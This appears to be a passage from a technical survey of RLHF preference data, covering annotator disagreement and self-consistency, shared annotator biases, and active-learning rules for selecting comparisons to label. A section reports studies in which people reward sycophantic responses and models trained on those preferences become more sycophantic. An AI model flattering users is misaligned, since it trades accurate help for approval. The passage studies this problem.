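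That figure shows that several responses can be acceptable, but it is weak evidence of distinct points of view. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted responses independently at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had more than one majority-approved response. People can also find two responses acceptable and still prefer one of them.

Ali and colleagues provide better evidence that some disagreement is related to demographic differences. Men rated the same responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. But agreement on toxicity within each demographic group was also low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 to 0.44), so a developer who knew someone's group would still know little about their individual ratings.

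Kraus and Kroll argue that disagreement is informative in subjective tasks, but that keeping every label is a mistake because annotators make errors in every task. Researchers distinguish valid disagreement from error in different ways. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats disagreement about how good the responses are as valid only if annotators still prefer the same response, which would exclude the diverging preferences that Zhang and colleagues studied.

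The main reply to the argument for preserving disagreement is that a deployed chatbot still has to do something. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) observes that methods meant to respect diverse values typically gather a group's preferences and combine them into a single choice. A chatbot can sometimes avoid making a single choice, for example by giving both dates for Malaysian independence or letting users choose how long its answers should be, but it can't both help with the video game and refuse. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* suggests offering several answers, matching a model to each user, or picking a model at random in proportion to its support, but someone still has to decide which requests to handle in these ways.

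The reply is right about behaviour, but it doesn't justify throwing away the dissenting labels before anyone has made that decision. A developer might reasonably refuse a request if a sizeable minority considers it dangerous, or ask a question when a prompt has two readings. Both policies depend on knowing that people disagreed. Automatic evaluation can also discourage these policies. Among the most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by a judge model, Zhang and colleagues found six underspecified ones where a chatbot had asked for clarification, and the chatbot that asked lost on five of the six. Storing every label with an anonymous annotator ID costs little and lets a developer change the policy later, which isn't possible with a dataset of majority votes.

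## Whether a label records a stable preference

Storing every label is worthwhile only if the labels reflect stable preferences. An annotator who disagrees with the majority may have a firm preference, or may have chosen a response only because the form required a choice and would choose the other tomorrow. Asking the same annotator again can help distinguish the two cases.

### Asking the same person twice

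Self-consistency is how often one annotator gives the same answer to the same or an equivalent item. A developer can test it by repeating a comparison after a delay, rewording it without changing its meaning, or swapping the order of the responses. Ghafouri and colleagues use the same formula for all three tests. If annotator $a$ sees each comparison $x$ in a set $X$ under two conditions, $c_1$ and $c_2$, that should make no difference, their self-consistency is

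$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mathbb{1}[r_a(x,c_1)=r_a(x,c_2)]$$

Here $r_a$ is the annotator's answer, and each match counts as 1. For scores out of 100, two answers match if they are within about 15 points.

Self-consistency can separate situations that agreement between people cannot. In each row below, 70% of all labels favour response A.

| How people choose | Agreement between two people | Self-consistency |
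|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 70% of the time | 58% | 58% |
| Half always pick A, half pick it 40% of the time | 58% | 76% |
| 70% of people always pick A, 30% never do | 58% | 100% |

If person $i$ picks A with probability $\theta_i$ each time, average self-consistency exceeds agreement between people by twice the variance of $\theta_i$ across people. The gap therefore measures how much people's tastes differ. But people remember some of their earlier answers, which raises self-consistency and makes the gap too large.

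Few preference datasets include repeated labels from the same person, and those that do are small. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 68% of their choices after three days, with a move to "about the same" counted as a change. They repeated 73.9% of the 46 choices where they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better". One would expect stronger preferences to be more stable, but with so few comparisons the difference could easily be due to chance.

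People also give different answers when the form of the question changes. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 participants from the PRISM dataset to talk to four chatbots side by side. Participants scored each conversation and ranked the four chatbots in the same sitting. The chatbot with the highest score was also ranked first in 68.8% of trials, against 25% expected by chance. Screen position had only a small effect, as the chatbot in the last of the four positions was ranked first 28.6% of the time. Participants' general wishes seemed steadier, since 92% agreed that what they had written about ideal AI behaviour two years earlier still held, but this was an easier test because they could see their old answer.

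A developer can also check consistency without repeating comparisons. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, and *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes testing for this instead of retesting. This avoids the problem of annotators remembering their earlier answers, but it takes many triples to identify a careless annotator, because random answers pass the test 75% of the time.

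High self-consistency doesn't make a label right. Annotators who always choose the longer response agree with one another and with their own earlier labels, whether or not that response is correct. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean emotionally supportive and always chooses the more comforting response is just as consistent, but often disagrees with the others. Repeating the comparisons wouldn't reveal that this annotator is answering a different question, though interviews or written justifications might. Tying annotators' pay to self-consistency, an option that *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) analyses, could encourage them to follow a simple rule, since that is the easiest way to be consistent.

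### The argument that some labels are not preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that RLHF researchers have studied how to combine labels but neglected the question of whether the labels record preferences at all.

1. RLHF assumes that annotators have preferences about responses, that the task captures those preferences, and that combining many labels recovers what people want.
2. People often answer questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated.
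3. Even people with relevant views often construct a preference on the spot, from whatever they happen to notice. They may choose one option over another and then give the rejected one a higher rating.
4. Both problems are most likely when a question is unfamiliar, ambiguous or about values, as many questions about chatbots' behaviour are.
5. A single label looks the same whether or not there is a preference behind it.
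6. Developers should therefore test whether labels express preferences before deciding how to combine them.

Decades of survey research and psychology support the second and third premises. The fourth is more doubtful for RLHF, because choosing between two responses on a screen is more concrete than giving an opinion on government policy. Ghafouri and colleagues concede this and accept that annotators probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

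They divide labels into four types. The examples come from PRISM, and each pair of scores is one person's ratings of the same response on two occasions.

| Type | Example | Scores | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no real preference | A correct explanation of geocaching | 89, 15 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference: a judgement made on the spot | A noncommittal answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
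| Measurement artifact: a failure of the task or of attention | A response that only repeated the prompt | 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference, possibly still unsettled | A response agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good | 63, 85 | Train on it |

### How strong the evidence is

All the evidence comes from ratings, not from choices between two responses. In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases where one person had rated two very similar items. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them (19.9%). This probably overstates how often people contradicted themselves, because the responses were identical in only 65 of the 136 cases, and people may have good reason to score different responses differently. Ghafouri and colleagues counted identical responses only among the inconsistent pairs, so the rate of inconsistency for exact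 repeats is unknown.

A wider search found 43,933 similar pairs, of which 54.9% were inconsistent. But PRISM's 1,500 participants had only five or six conversations each and can't have repeated themselves that often. Most of these pairs are probably different responses to the same prompt, since participants saw up to four responses at once.

The researchers then classified the 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, response and chatbot were all the same. They counted 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four measurement artifacts and one genuine preference. In one case, a person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Because the researchers picked these cases for their inconsistency, the counts don't measure how common each type is among labels in general. The classification also depended partly on content, because the researchers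 called a case a non-attitude if they could think of no plausible preference about it. This helps explain why all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were classified as non-attitudes.

PRISM's rating slider may explain some of the swings. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) reports spikes at 50, where participants had not moved the slider, and at both ends of the scale. The greeting's score of 50 may be an artifact of an unmoved slider. After the first turn, participants saw two responses from the same chatbot at a time, so some of the exact repeats may have appeared side by side.

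Annotators who choose between two responses don't have to place each one on a rating scale, which people use differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgements, the share of scores at either end of a five-point scale ranged from 10% for one annotator to 81% for another, and annotators agreed more when they compared items in pairs. But a forced choice still produces a label when the annotator has no preference, for example between two greetings.

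For the second dataset, *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100, with no responses to judge. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts, which gave 673 pairs of scores, and 240 (35.7%) differed by at least 15 points. By their own analysis, however, one prompt was more harmful than the other in four of the seven pairs, so people should have scored those prompts differently.

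The other three pairs are a better test, because the researchers judged the prompts in each pair equivalent. Scores within these pairs differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. The rate was 5% for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives and 24% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person scored the reactor prompts 100 and 0. The wording may still matter, because "rapidly increase reactivity, ignoring alarms" in one prompt sounds more like sabotage than the request to maximise power output in the other. But a careful reader is unlikely to consider the second prompt completely harmless.

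The finding that 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm flip when inconsistent annotators are removed is based on a different measure of inconsistency. For each annotator, the researchers divided how much the person's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm, by how much they varied across randomly chosen prompts. They then simulated majority votes by five people, drawn either from the whole pool or from the half with the lower ratios.

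However, a high ratio may reflect careful judgement. Suppose five prompts on one theme range from mild to severe. An annotator who scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 will look less consistent than one who gives all five a 90. This may help explain why the "consistent" half gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret that difference as a sign that inconsistency makes judgements more permissive.

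The 18.6% is also hard to reproduce. The paper's appendix reports 17 flipped prompts, or 11.3% of the 150. Another 11 flipped when the simulation used only the inconsistent half. The two counts add up to 18.7%, so the published figure may combine them. Since Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts, removing a random half of the annotators might flip some verdicts too. The simulation shows that the choice of annotators matters for close cases, but not that the excluded people had no preferences.

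### Objections and replies

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention, the simplest explanation for inconsistent labels, does not fully explain them, because inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks and varies with content and wording. The reactor prompts support this argument. Careless scoring should shift both averages about equally, but the first prompt averaged 79.6 and the second 64.7. Inattention is still a good explanation for the responses that merely repeated the prompt, and perhaps for some of the greetings.

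Another objection is that better statistical models can account for the noise, for instance by estimating each annotator's reliability and each item's difficulty. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that the four types need different treatment, and that extra noise parameters would make it harder to distinguish a label with no information from one that depends on the wording. That distinction matters a great deal for describing people's values, but less for training a reward model on two greetings, because if nobody has a preference, labels will split about evenly and the model will correctly learn a reward gap near zero.

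Defenders of current practice also expect inconsistencies to average out over many thousands of labels, but Ghafouri and colleagues reply that only random ones do. Suppose 60% of annotators read carefully and choose the better response, A, 80% of the time. If the other 40% choose at random, A still gets 68% of the votes. If they instead choose the longer response, and B is longer, A gets 48%, and collecting more labels would make the developer more confident that B is better.

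Repeating items to check consistency adds little to a project's cost. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. At 50 cents a label, repeating 5% of a 10,000-label project would cost $250. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to spot someone answering at random but not to rank annotators. A consistency rate of 70% measured on 20 repeats has a margin of error of about 20 points. They acknowledge that it is still unknown whether filtering or reweighting labels by consistency produces better reward models. Stiennon and colleagues found that dropping doubtful labels made their reward model worse, which is a reason for caution.

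### Biases that annotators share

The best-documented bias that annotators share is a preference for longer responses. In PRISM-X, where opening responses averaged roughly 300 characters, Kirk and colleagues found that the odds of people choosing a response rose by 57% for every 100 characters of extra length. If two responses were otherwise equally attractive, people would choose the one that was 100 characters longer 61% of the time. Some of this preference is reasonable, because longer responses can contain more useful detail.

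Kirk and colleagues also had a language model score the conversations for several traits, and estimated each trait's effect while holding length and the other traits constant. Each extra point of sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) on a ten-point scale was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher out of 100. Specific, tailored content had about twice that effect. Taking a clear position instead of hedging had no measurable effect on ratings and only a small effect on rankings, so this study offers little evidence that people reward confidence.

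Evidence from existing preference datasets is more mixed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how strongly responses agreed with users' claims. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons where the preferred response agreed more strongly, minus the share where it agreed less strongly.

| | Anthropic's public data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
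|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred response less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims (points) | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is harmless, since a chatbot should agree with a user who is right. The 23.4-point gap in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on responses to their own prompts, is the worrying figure. Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values, shows no such preference. The datasets differ in their prompts, chatbots and annotators, so it is unclear which of these explains the contrast.

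Experiments give firmer evidence that flattery itself wins approval. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of sycophantic responses about 9% higher than the alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

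Tone accounts for part of the appeal. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) reports an experiment using moral advice rewritten to sound more open to the reader's view, with its verdict unchanged. People strongly preferred the rewrites when a person had written the original, but preferred them only slightly when a model had. A developer who penalised every response annotators found pleasant would therefore lose some ordinary courtesy as well.

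Whether any of this counts as bias depends on what the label is for. People may sincerely and consistently enjoy flattery, and the label then accurately records what they like but is a poor guide to what will help them. Training then strengthens the pattern. Models that Kirk and colleagues trained on PRISM preferences were wordier and more sycophantic than the original, and participants preferred them.

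Lambert considers length and formatting biases easier to detect and reduce than sycophancy. He raises the open question of whether having someone other than the prompt's author choose between the responses could reduce sycophancy. That person has less reason to enjoy the flattery but also knows less about what the author wanted.

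## Rules for picking the next comparison to label

A developer who trusts the annotators enough to pay for more labels must then decide which comparisons to send them. Most selection rules pick comparisons whose outcome the reward model can't predict, but a new label helps much more when the model lacks relevant training data than when people's choices vary.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) uses the standard names for the two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is randomness in the labels themselves. *Epistemic uncertainty* is uncertainty in the model's estimate of the true preference probability, and more labels can reduce it.

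For a single comparison, aleatoric uncertainty depends on $\theta$, the probability that an annotator chooses the first response. The usual measure is entropy, in bits:

$$h(\theta) = -\theta\log_2\theta - (1-\theta)\log_2(1-\theta)$$

Entropy is 1 bit when annotators split evenly and 0 when they are unanimous, so high entropy and low agreement go together.

| Annotators who choose the more popular response | Expected agreement | Entropy (bits) |
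|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 60% | 52% | 0.97 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.88 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.72 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.47 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

A comparison that splits annotators evenly has 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty, however much data the model has trained on. A model trained on 1,000 labels for very similar comparisons, split 500 each way, will correctly predict 0.5, and the next label will still be equally likely to favor either response. A barely trained model might also predict 0.5 for a comparison on which 95% of people would choose the same response. Both models predict 0.5, but only the barely trained one can improve much from another label.

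The boundary between the two kinds depends on the model's inputs, because some of the randomness becomes predictable if they include the annotator's ID.

### Uncertainty sampling

The simplest rule needs only one reward model. The developer computes the reward gap for every unlabelled comparison, converts it to a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, and sends annotators the comparisons with probabilities closest to 0.5. This is the same as choosing the comparisons with the smallest reward gaps.

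Uncertainty sampling works well if labels are about equally noisy everywhere, because the comparisons with the most total uncertainty are then the ones where the model has the most left to learn. Gleave and Irving argue that preference data doesn't meet this condition. In the summary comparisons they studied, label noise varied a lot and was often large enough to obscure how much the model had left to learn. Uncertainty sampling then uses much of the labeling budget on near-ties.

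### Disagreement among several reward models

One way to separate ignorance from noise is to train several reward models on the same labels, with some randomness in how each one is trained. Where the labels settle what people prefer, the models should make similar predictions. Elsewhere the predictions depend on accidents of training and tend to spread out. If model $k$ of $K$ gives probability $p_k$ to the first response, and $\bar p$ is the average, the spread is

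$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k - \bar p)^2$$

Christiano and colleagues used this rule for their simulated robots and Atari games. They trained three reward models, each on a random resample of the labels. They then drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and showed people the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. They called this a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate how useful each answer would be. Gleave and Irving estimated that the rule succeeded on around three quarters of the tasks. The experiments that compared it with random choice used synthetic labels, which always favoured the clip with the higher true reward, so the rule sometimes did harm even when the labels had no human error.

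An older method, query by committee, has each model vote for a response and selects the comparisons with the most even vote. This ignores how confident each model is. If half the models predict a 0.49 probability that the first response is preferred and half predict 0.51, the vote is evenly split, although all the models give the two responses nearly equal chances.

### Expected information gain

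A more principled rule is to pick the comparison whose label would most reduce uncertainty about the reward model's parameters. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) introduced a version of this rule called BALD, for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement. The paper treats a comparison as a classification problem in which the prediction depends only on the difference between two hidden values, much as in the Bradley-Terry model.

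Calculating the gain directly would be very slow. For each unlabelled comparison, one would have to suppose that the annotator chose A, update the model, measure the remaining uncertainty, and then do the same for B. With a million comparisons that is two million updates. Houlsby and colleagues avoided this by using a symmetry of information theory: the label carries exactly as much information about the parameters as the parameters carry about the label. If $y$ is the label on comparison $x$, $\phi$ is the parameters and $D$ is the labels so far,

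$$\text{gain} = H[y \mid x, D] - \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[H[y \mid x, \phi]\big]$$

where $H$ is entropy and the average is over the parameter values that remain plausible. With several reward models standing in for those values, this becomes

$$\text{gain} = h(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} h(p_k)$$

The first term is the total uncertainty about the label. The second is the average uncertainty that would remain after learning which model is right, and it estimates the aleatoric part. The difference is the epistemic part.

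The table applies the rules to four hypothetical comparisons.

| | All models predict 0.5 | Half predict 0.1, half 0.9 | Half predict 0.5, half 0.9 | All models predict 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| Entropy of the average (bits) | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Information gain (bits) | 0 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0 |

Entropy gives the first two comparisons the same score. It also ranks the first above the third, although the models can learn something from the third and nothing from the first.

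The 0.53 is the reduction in entropy, in bits, from one label. Suppose the two halves of the ensemble represent two hypotheses that are equally likely at first, that 90% of people prefer A and that only 10% do. If an annotator chooses A, the probability of the first hypothesis rises from 50% to 90%, because that choice is nine times as likely under it, and the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47. Two annotators would agree 82% of the time under either hypothesis, but only half the time if the unanimous prediction of 0.5 is correct.

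Variance and information gain produce similar rankings in the table, but variance leans more towards contested comparisons. When the models' predictions are close together,

$$\text{gain} \approx \frac{\text{variance}}{2\ln 2 \;\bar p(1-\bar p)}$$

so information gain is roughly the variance divided by the noise in the label. Suppose a developer has ten labels on each of two kinds of comparison, one that splits people 50:50 and one that splits them 90:10. A share estimated from ten labels has a variance of $\theta(1-\theta)/10$, which is 0.025 for the even split and 0.009 for the other. A developer who kept choosing by variance would end up buying nearly three labels on the even split for each one on the other. The information gain is about 0.07 bits for both.

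Houlsby and colleagues tested the rules on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points on the boundary between two categories. Entropy and the committee vote both did badly, while BALD avoided the noisy block. On many of the real datasets, entropy did about as well as BALD, which the researchers took as a sign that those data contained little noise. Preference data is more like the artificial dataset, since two people often agree only 60% to 80% of the time.

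The formula can also help to choose annotators, and Liu and colleagues suggest choosing them together with the comparisons. If an annotator answers at random 40% of the time, predictions of 0.1 and 0.9 become 0.26 and 0.74, and the gain from that person's label falls from 0.53 bits to 0.17, about a third of the gain from a careful annotator's label.

### Volume removal in robotics

Robotics researchers developed a different rule, for people comparing the movements of a robot or a simulated car. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, wanted to learn how a person would like a car to drive. In this approach, the reward is a weighted sum of features such as speed, and learning it means finding the person's weights, $\omega$. One can picture the plausible weights as a region of space. Each answer makes some of them less plausible and so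 cuts away part of the region. Volume removal chooses the question that should cut away the most:

$$\max_Q\; \mathbb{E}_q\,\mathbb{E}_\omega\big[1 - P(q \mid Q, \omega)\big]$$

Here $Q$ is the question and $q$ is the answer. With two options, the expression simplifies to $2\bar p(1-\bar p)$, where $\bar p$ is the average probability of choosing the first option across the plausible weights. This value depends only on $\bar p$, so volume removal ranks pairs in the same order as uncertainty sampling applied to the average prediction.

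Awkwardly, comparing an option with itself gets the highest possible score, as Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) found in *Asking Easy Questions*. In the formula, the person chooses each copy with probability 0.5 whatever the weights, so the score is 0.5, the maximum. The 2019 paper calls this question "the global solution", but other pairs whose average is 0.5 tie with it. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) more accurately calls it "a global solution".

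The tie still matters, because informative pairs rarely average exactly 0.5. If half the plausible weights give a probability of 0.1 and half give 0.8, the average is 0.45 and the score is 0.495. Labeling that pair would provide 0.40 bits of information, but the pair ranks below a comparison of an option with itself, which provides none.

Bıyık and colleagues explain that volume removal had worked fairly well in practice because the search for the highest-scoring question usually gets stuck before it reaches the useless one. The method still tends to produce questions that are hard to answer, such as whether a robot should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. If a developer instead scores every pair in a finite pool of chatbot responses, the search can't get stuck, so volume removal may select near-duplicates, which such pools often contain.

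Bıyık and colleagues recommend information gain instead, which is no harder to compute in their setting and gives identical options the lowest possible score. In four simulated tasks, it learned simulated people's weights faster than volume removal did, though these people behaved exactly as the choice model assumed. The researchers then ran a study with 15 people on simulated tasks and 12 on a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had chosen them. Participants found the information-gain questions easier, and on the two simulated tasks they preferred the behaviour that the robot or car had learned from those questions.

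Under the same paper's stopping rule, the developer subtracts a penalty for asking each question from its information gain, and stops when every remaining question has a negative net value. For chatbot responses, the penalty could include reading time, which would lower the net value of long comparisons.

### Avoiding near-duplicates in a batch

These rules score comparisons one at a time, but developers send comparisons out in batches. If 50 prompts ask for the same kind of cover letter and the model is unsure about all of them, all 50 may enter the batch, although the model would probably learn little more after the first few labels. Kaufmann and colleagues list diversity as a separate criterion for this reason.

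Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, add a bonus for unusual prompts to BALD's information gain:

$$\text{score} = \text{gain} + \lambda\left(\log D(x) - \frac{\psi(n(x)+1)}{d}\right)$$

The method represents each prompt by the $d$ numbers in a language model's last layer. $D(x)$ is twice the distance from prompt $x$ to one of its nearest neighbours in the pool, so it is large for unusual prompts. $n(x)$ counts the prompts within half that distance that the developer has already chosen. The function $\psi$ grows roughly like a logarithm, and $\lambda$ sets how much diversity matters. Each time a comparison enters the batch, the counts around it rise and similar prompts lose some of their bonus. Only the counts need updating within a batch, so this takes little computation.

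*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik and Sadigh, 2024) uses a determinantal point process, a probability distribution over batches that makes batches of similar items unlikely. For two equally informative comparisons with similarity $s$, the probability of choosing both is proportional to $1 - s^2$. This factor is 0.99 when $s = 0.1$ and 0.19 when $s = 0.9$, so the dissimilar pair is about five times as likely to be chosen.

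A drawback of the diversity bonus is that it can favor prompts that are unusual because they are garbled or because few users would send them. Whoever sets the size of the bonus has to judge how much such prompts matter.

### Choosing the comparisons the model is surest about

*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) presents a rule designed for DPO, which has no separate reward model. One round on the paper's Reddit summarisation task goes as follows.

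1. Draw 8,192 prompts at random and have the current model write eight responses to each.
2. Estimate the entropy of the model's responses to each prompt, using the formula below, and keep the 2,048 prompts with the highest entropy.
3. Generate a pair of responses to each of these prompts and calculate the reward gap that DPO implies between them.
4. Label the 128 pairs with the largest margin, meaning the size of that gap in either direction.
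5. Retrain from the original model on all the labels collected so far.

The entropy in step 2 is

$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{8}\sum_{n=1}^{8}\log \pi(y_n \mid x)$$

This measures how varied the model's responses are, which is different from the entropy of a preference label. A request for a poem would score highly whether or not people disagree about which poem is better. The score also tends to be higher for prompts with long responses, because it sums log-probabilities over every token.

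Step 4 is the opposite of uncertainty sampling. A large margin means the model is confident, so a pair with a predicted probability of 0.95 would go near the front of the queue instead of the back. Muldrew and colleagues reason that the most valuable labels are the ones that prove a confident prediction wrong. In DPO, the size of the update from one label is proportional to the probability the model gave the opposite choice. For a prediction of 0.95, that probability is 0.95 if the label contradicts the prediction and 0.05 if it agrees. For a near-tie, it is about 0.5 either way.

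Whether this rule helps depends on how often the model is wrong. If annotators choose the first response with probability $\theta$ and the model predicts $p$, the average update over many labels is proportional to $\theta - p$. The size of this difference is at most about 0.5 for a near-tie. For a confident prediction of $p = 0.95$, it can reach 0.95 if the prediction is wrong but is close to zero if it is right. The rule therefore helps while the model makes many confident mistakes, which Muldrew and colleagues expect early in training, and they found many such mistakes among the pairs it selected. At the very start, the rule cannot rank pairs, because the model is identical to its reference and every implied reward gap is zero. The first batch of 128 labels brought no clear advantage.

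GPT-4 labeled the pairs in these experiments, and in a small check it repeated its choice over 90% of the time. People are less consistent, and the rule selects pairs with large margins, where a wrong label does the most damage. Muldrew and colleagues reported win rates 1 to 6 points higher than with random choice. The entropy step added no consistent benefit, so they recommend using the margin alone. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long with the two-step version as with random choice.

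Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, also look for clear differences, but they choose whole prompts rather than individual pairs. They generate several responses to a prompt, use a fixed reward model to predict the preference for every pair, and calculate the variance of those predictions. This variance measures how one model's predictions differ across many pairs, unlike ensemble variance, which measures how several models' predictions differ for one pair. A prompt such as "Are you an AI assistant?" gets nearly identical responses, so its variance is near zero, while a request for help with hacking may get both refusals and instructions. Guo and colleagues argue that low-variance prompts produce small DPO updates. The method relies on a reward model that already reflects people's preferences fairly well, because low variance may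 also mean that the model can't yet tell good responses from bad ones.

### Estimating a language model's uncertainty

The variance and information gain rules need several reward models that differ in a useful way, and training several large language models is expensive. Gleave and Irving made several copies of one pretrained language model and gave each copy a new, randomly initialized final layer. For each copy, they randomly counted each comparison twice or ignored it, with equal probability, and then trained the whole network.

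Melo and colleagues use a method that needs less computation. They run the language model over all the data once, save the numbers from its last layer, and train several small networks to predict preferences from them. Each network has a few million parameters, and the language model never changes, so a developer can use a very large language model on a single graphics processor.

A third option is to put error bars on the rewards, as *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) does. If one response scores 2 ± 1 and another 1 ± 0.5, the reward gap is between −0.5 and 2.5, so the probability of preferring the first is between 0.38 and 0.92. The developer can then choose responses by their best-case or worst-case reward as well as by their average reward.

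These estimates can be poor even when the model's predictions are good. Gleave and Irving's reward models were well calibrated, so when they gave a summary an 80% chance of winning, it won about 80% of the time. To test the epistemic part separately, Gleave and Irving trained a model on all the human labels and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on fewer labels, drawn from those predictions, and measured how closely disagreement among the models tracked their error. The rank correlation was only 0.25 with three models and 0.36 with 42. They suggest the likely reason is that all the models started from the same pretrained network and remained too similar. Melo and colleagues' small networks also share one language model, so they may have the same problem. The study covered a single task and models of at most 1.3 billion parameters, so Gleave and Irving's figures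 may not carry over to larger models.

Models that share a starting point can share mistakes. If every model in an ensemble predicts a 90% chance that a response will win, but 90% of people would reject it, both the variance and the information gain are zero. A developer using either rule would skip that comparison, even though labels on it would correct a large error. Random selection would sometimes include it.

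## Choosing a set of comparisons by statistical design

Most selection rules score each comparison separately. Optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics, instead evaluates whole sets of comparisons to find the one that would estimate a model's unknown parameters most precisely. The calculation depends mainly on the responses and little, if at all, on the labels, so a developer can sometimes choose an entire batch before anyone labels anything.

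### The information in one comparison

The method represents each response by a feature vector, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text. The last layer of a Llama model with 7 billion parameters gives 4,096 of them. As in the robotics studies, the simplest reward is a weighted sum of the features. The reward gap then depends only on $z$, the difference between the two responses' feature vectors, and on the weights $\theta$:

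$$p = \sigma(\theta^\top z)$$

Statisticians measure how much a label helps to estimate the weights by its Fisher information, which for one comparison is

$$p(1-p)\,zz^\top$$

The matrix $zz^\top$ gives the direction in feature space that the comparison tests. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when people split evenly, 0.09 when they split 90:10 and 0.0475 when they split 95:5. Liu and colleagues point out that a comparison is informative when the two responses have very different features and neither is almost certain to be preferred.

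Information from separate labels adds up, so a set of comparisons has the information matrix

$$M = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,z_i z_i^\top$$

With enough labels, $M^{-1}$ approximates the covariance matrix of the estimated weights, so the variance of the predicted reward gap for any comparison is about $z^\top M^{-1} z$.

### D-optimality and G-optimality

A design criterion turns the matrix into a single number to optimise. D-optimality maximises its determinant:

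$$\max \det M$$

The plausible weights form an ellipsoid, and a larger determinant means a smaller volume. G-optimality instead minimises the variance of the least certain prediction:

$$\min\, \max_z\; z^\top M^{-1} z$$

*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) relies on Kiefer and Wolfowitz's 1960 theorem. Under this theorem, the same design is both D-optimal and G-optimal if it specifies what share of the labels each comparison gets and every label counts equally. Developers can therefore solve the easier D-optimal problem to get the G-optimal design. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) uses a third criterion, A-optimality, which minimises the sum of the variances, because the goal is a short confidence interval for each individual score.

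Suppose there are two features and the labels so far give $M = \mathrm{diag}(10, 1)$, so the first weight has a variance of 0.1 and the second a variance of 1. The table shows the effect of one more label on a comparison whose $z$ has length 1.

| Next label | Determinant | Largest variance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 |
| Well-known direction, $p$ = 0.5 | 10.25 | 1 |
| Poorly known direction, $p$ = 0.5 | 12.5 | 0.80 |
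| Poorly known direction, $p$ = 0.95 | 10.475 | 0.95 |

Uncertainty sampling would give the two 50:50 comparisons the same score and rank the 95:5 comparison last. D-optimality would rank the 95:5 comparison above the 50:50 comparison along the direction the developer already knows well, because the developer knows so little about the feature that the 95:5 comparison tests.

The general formula for adding one comparison is

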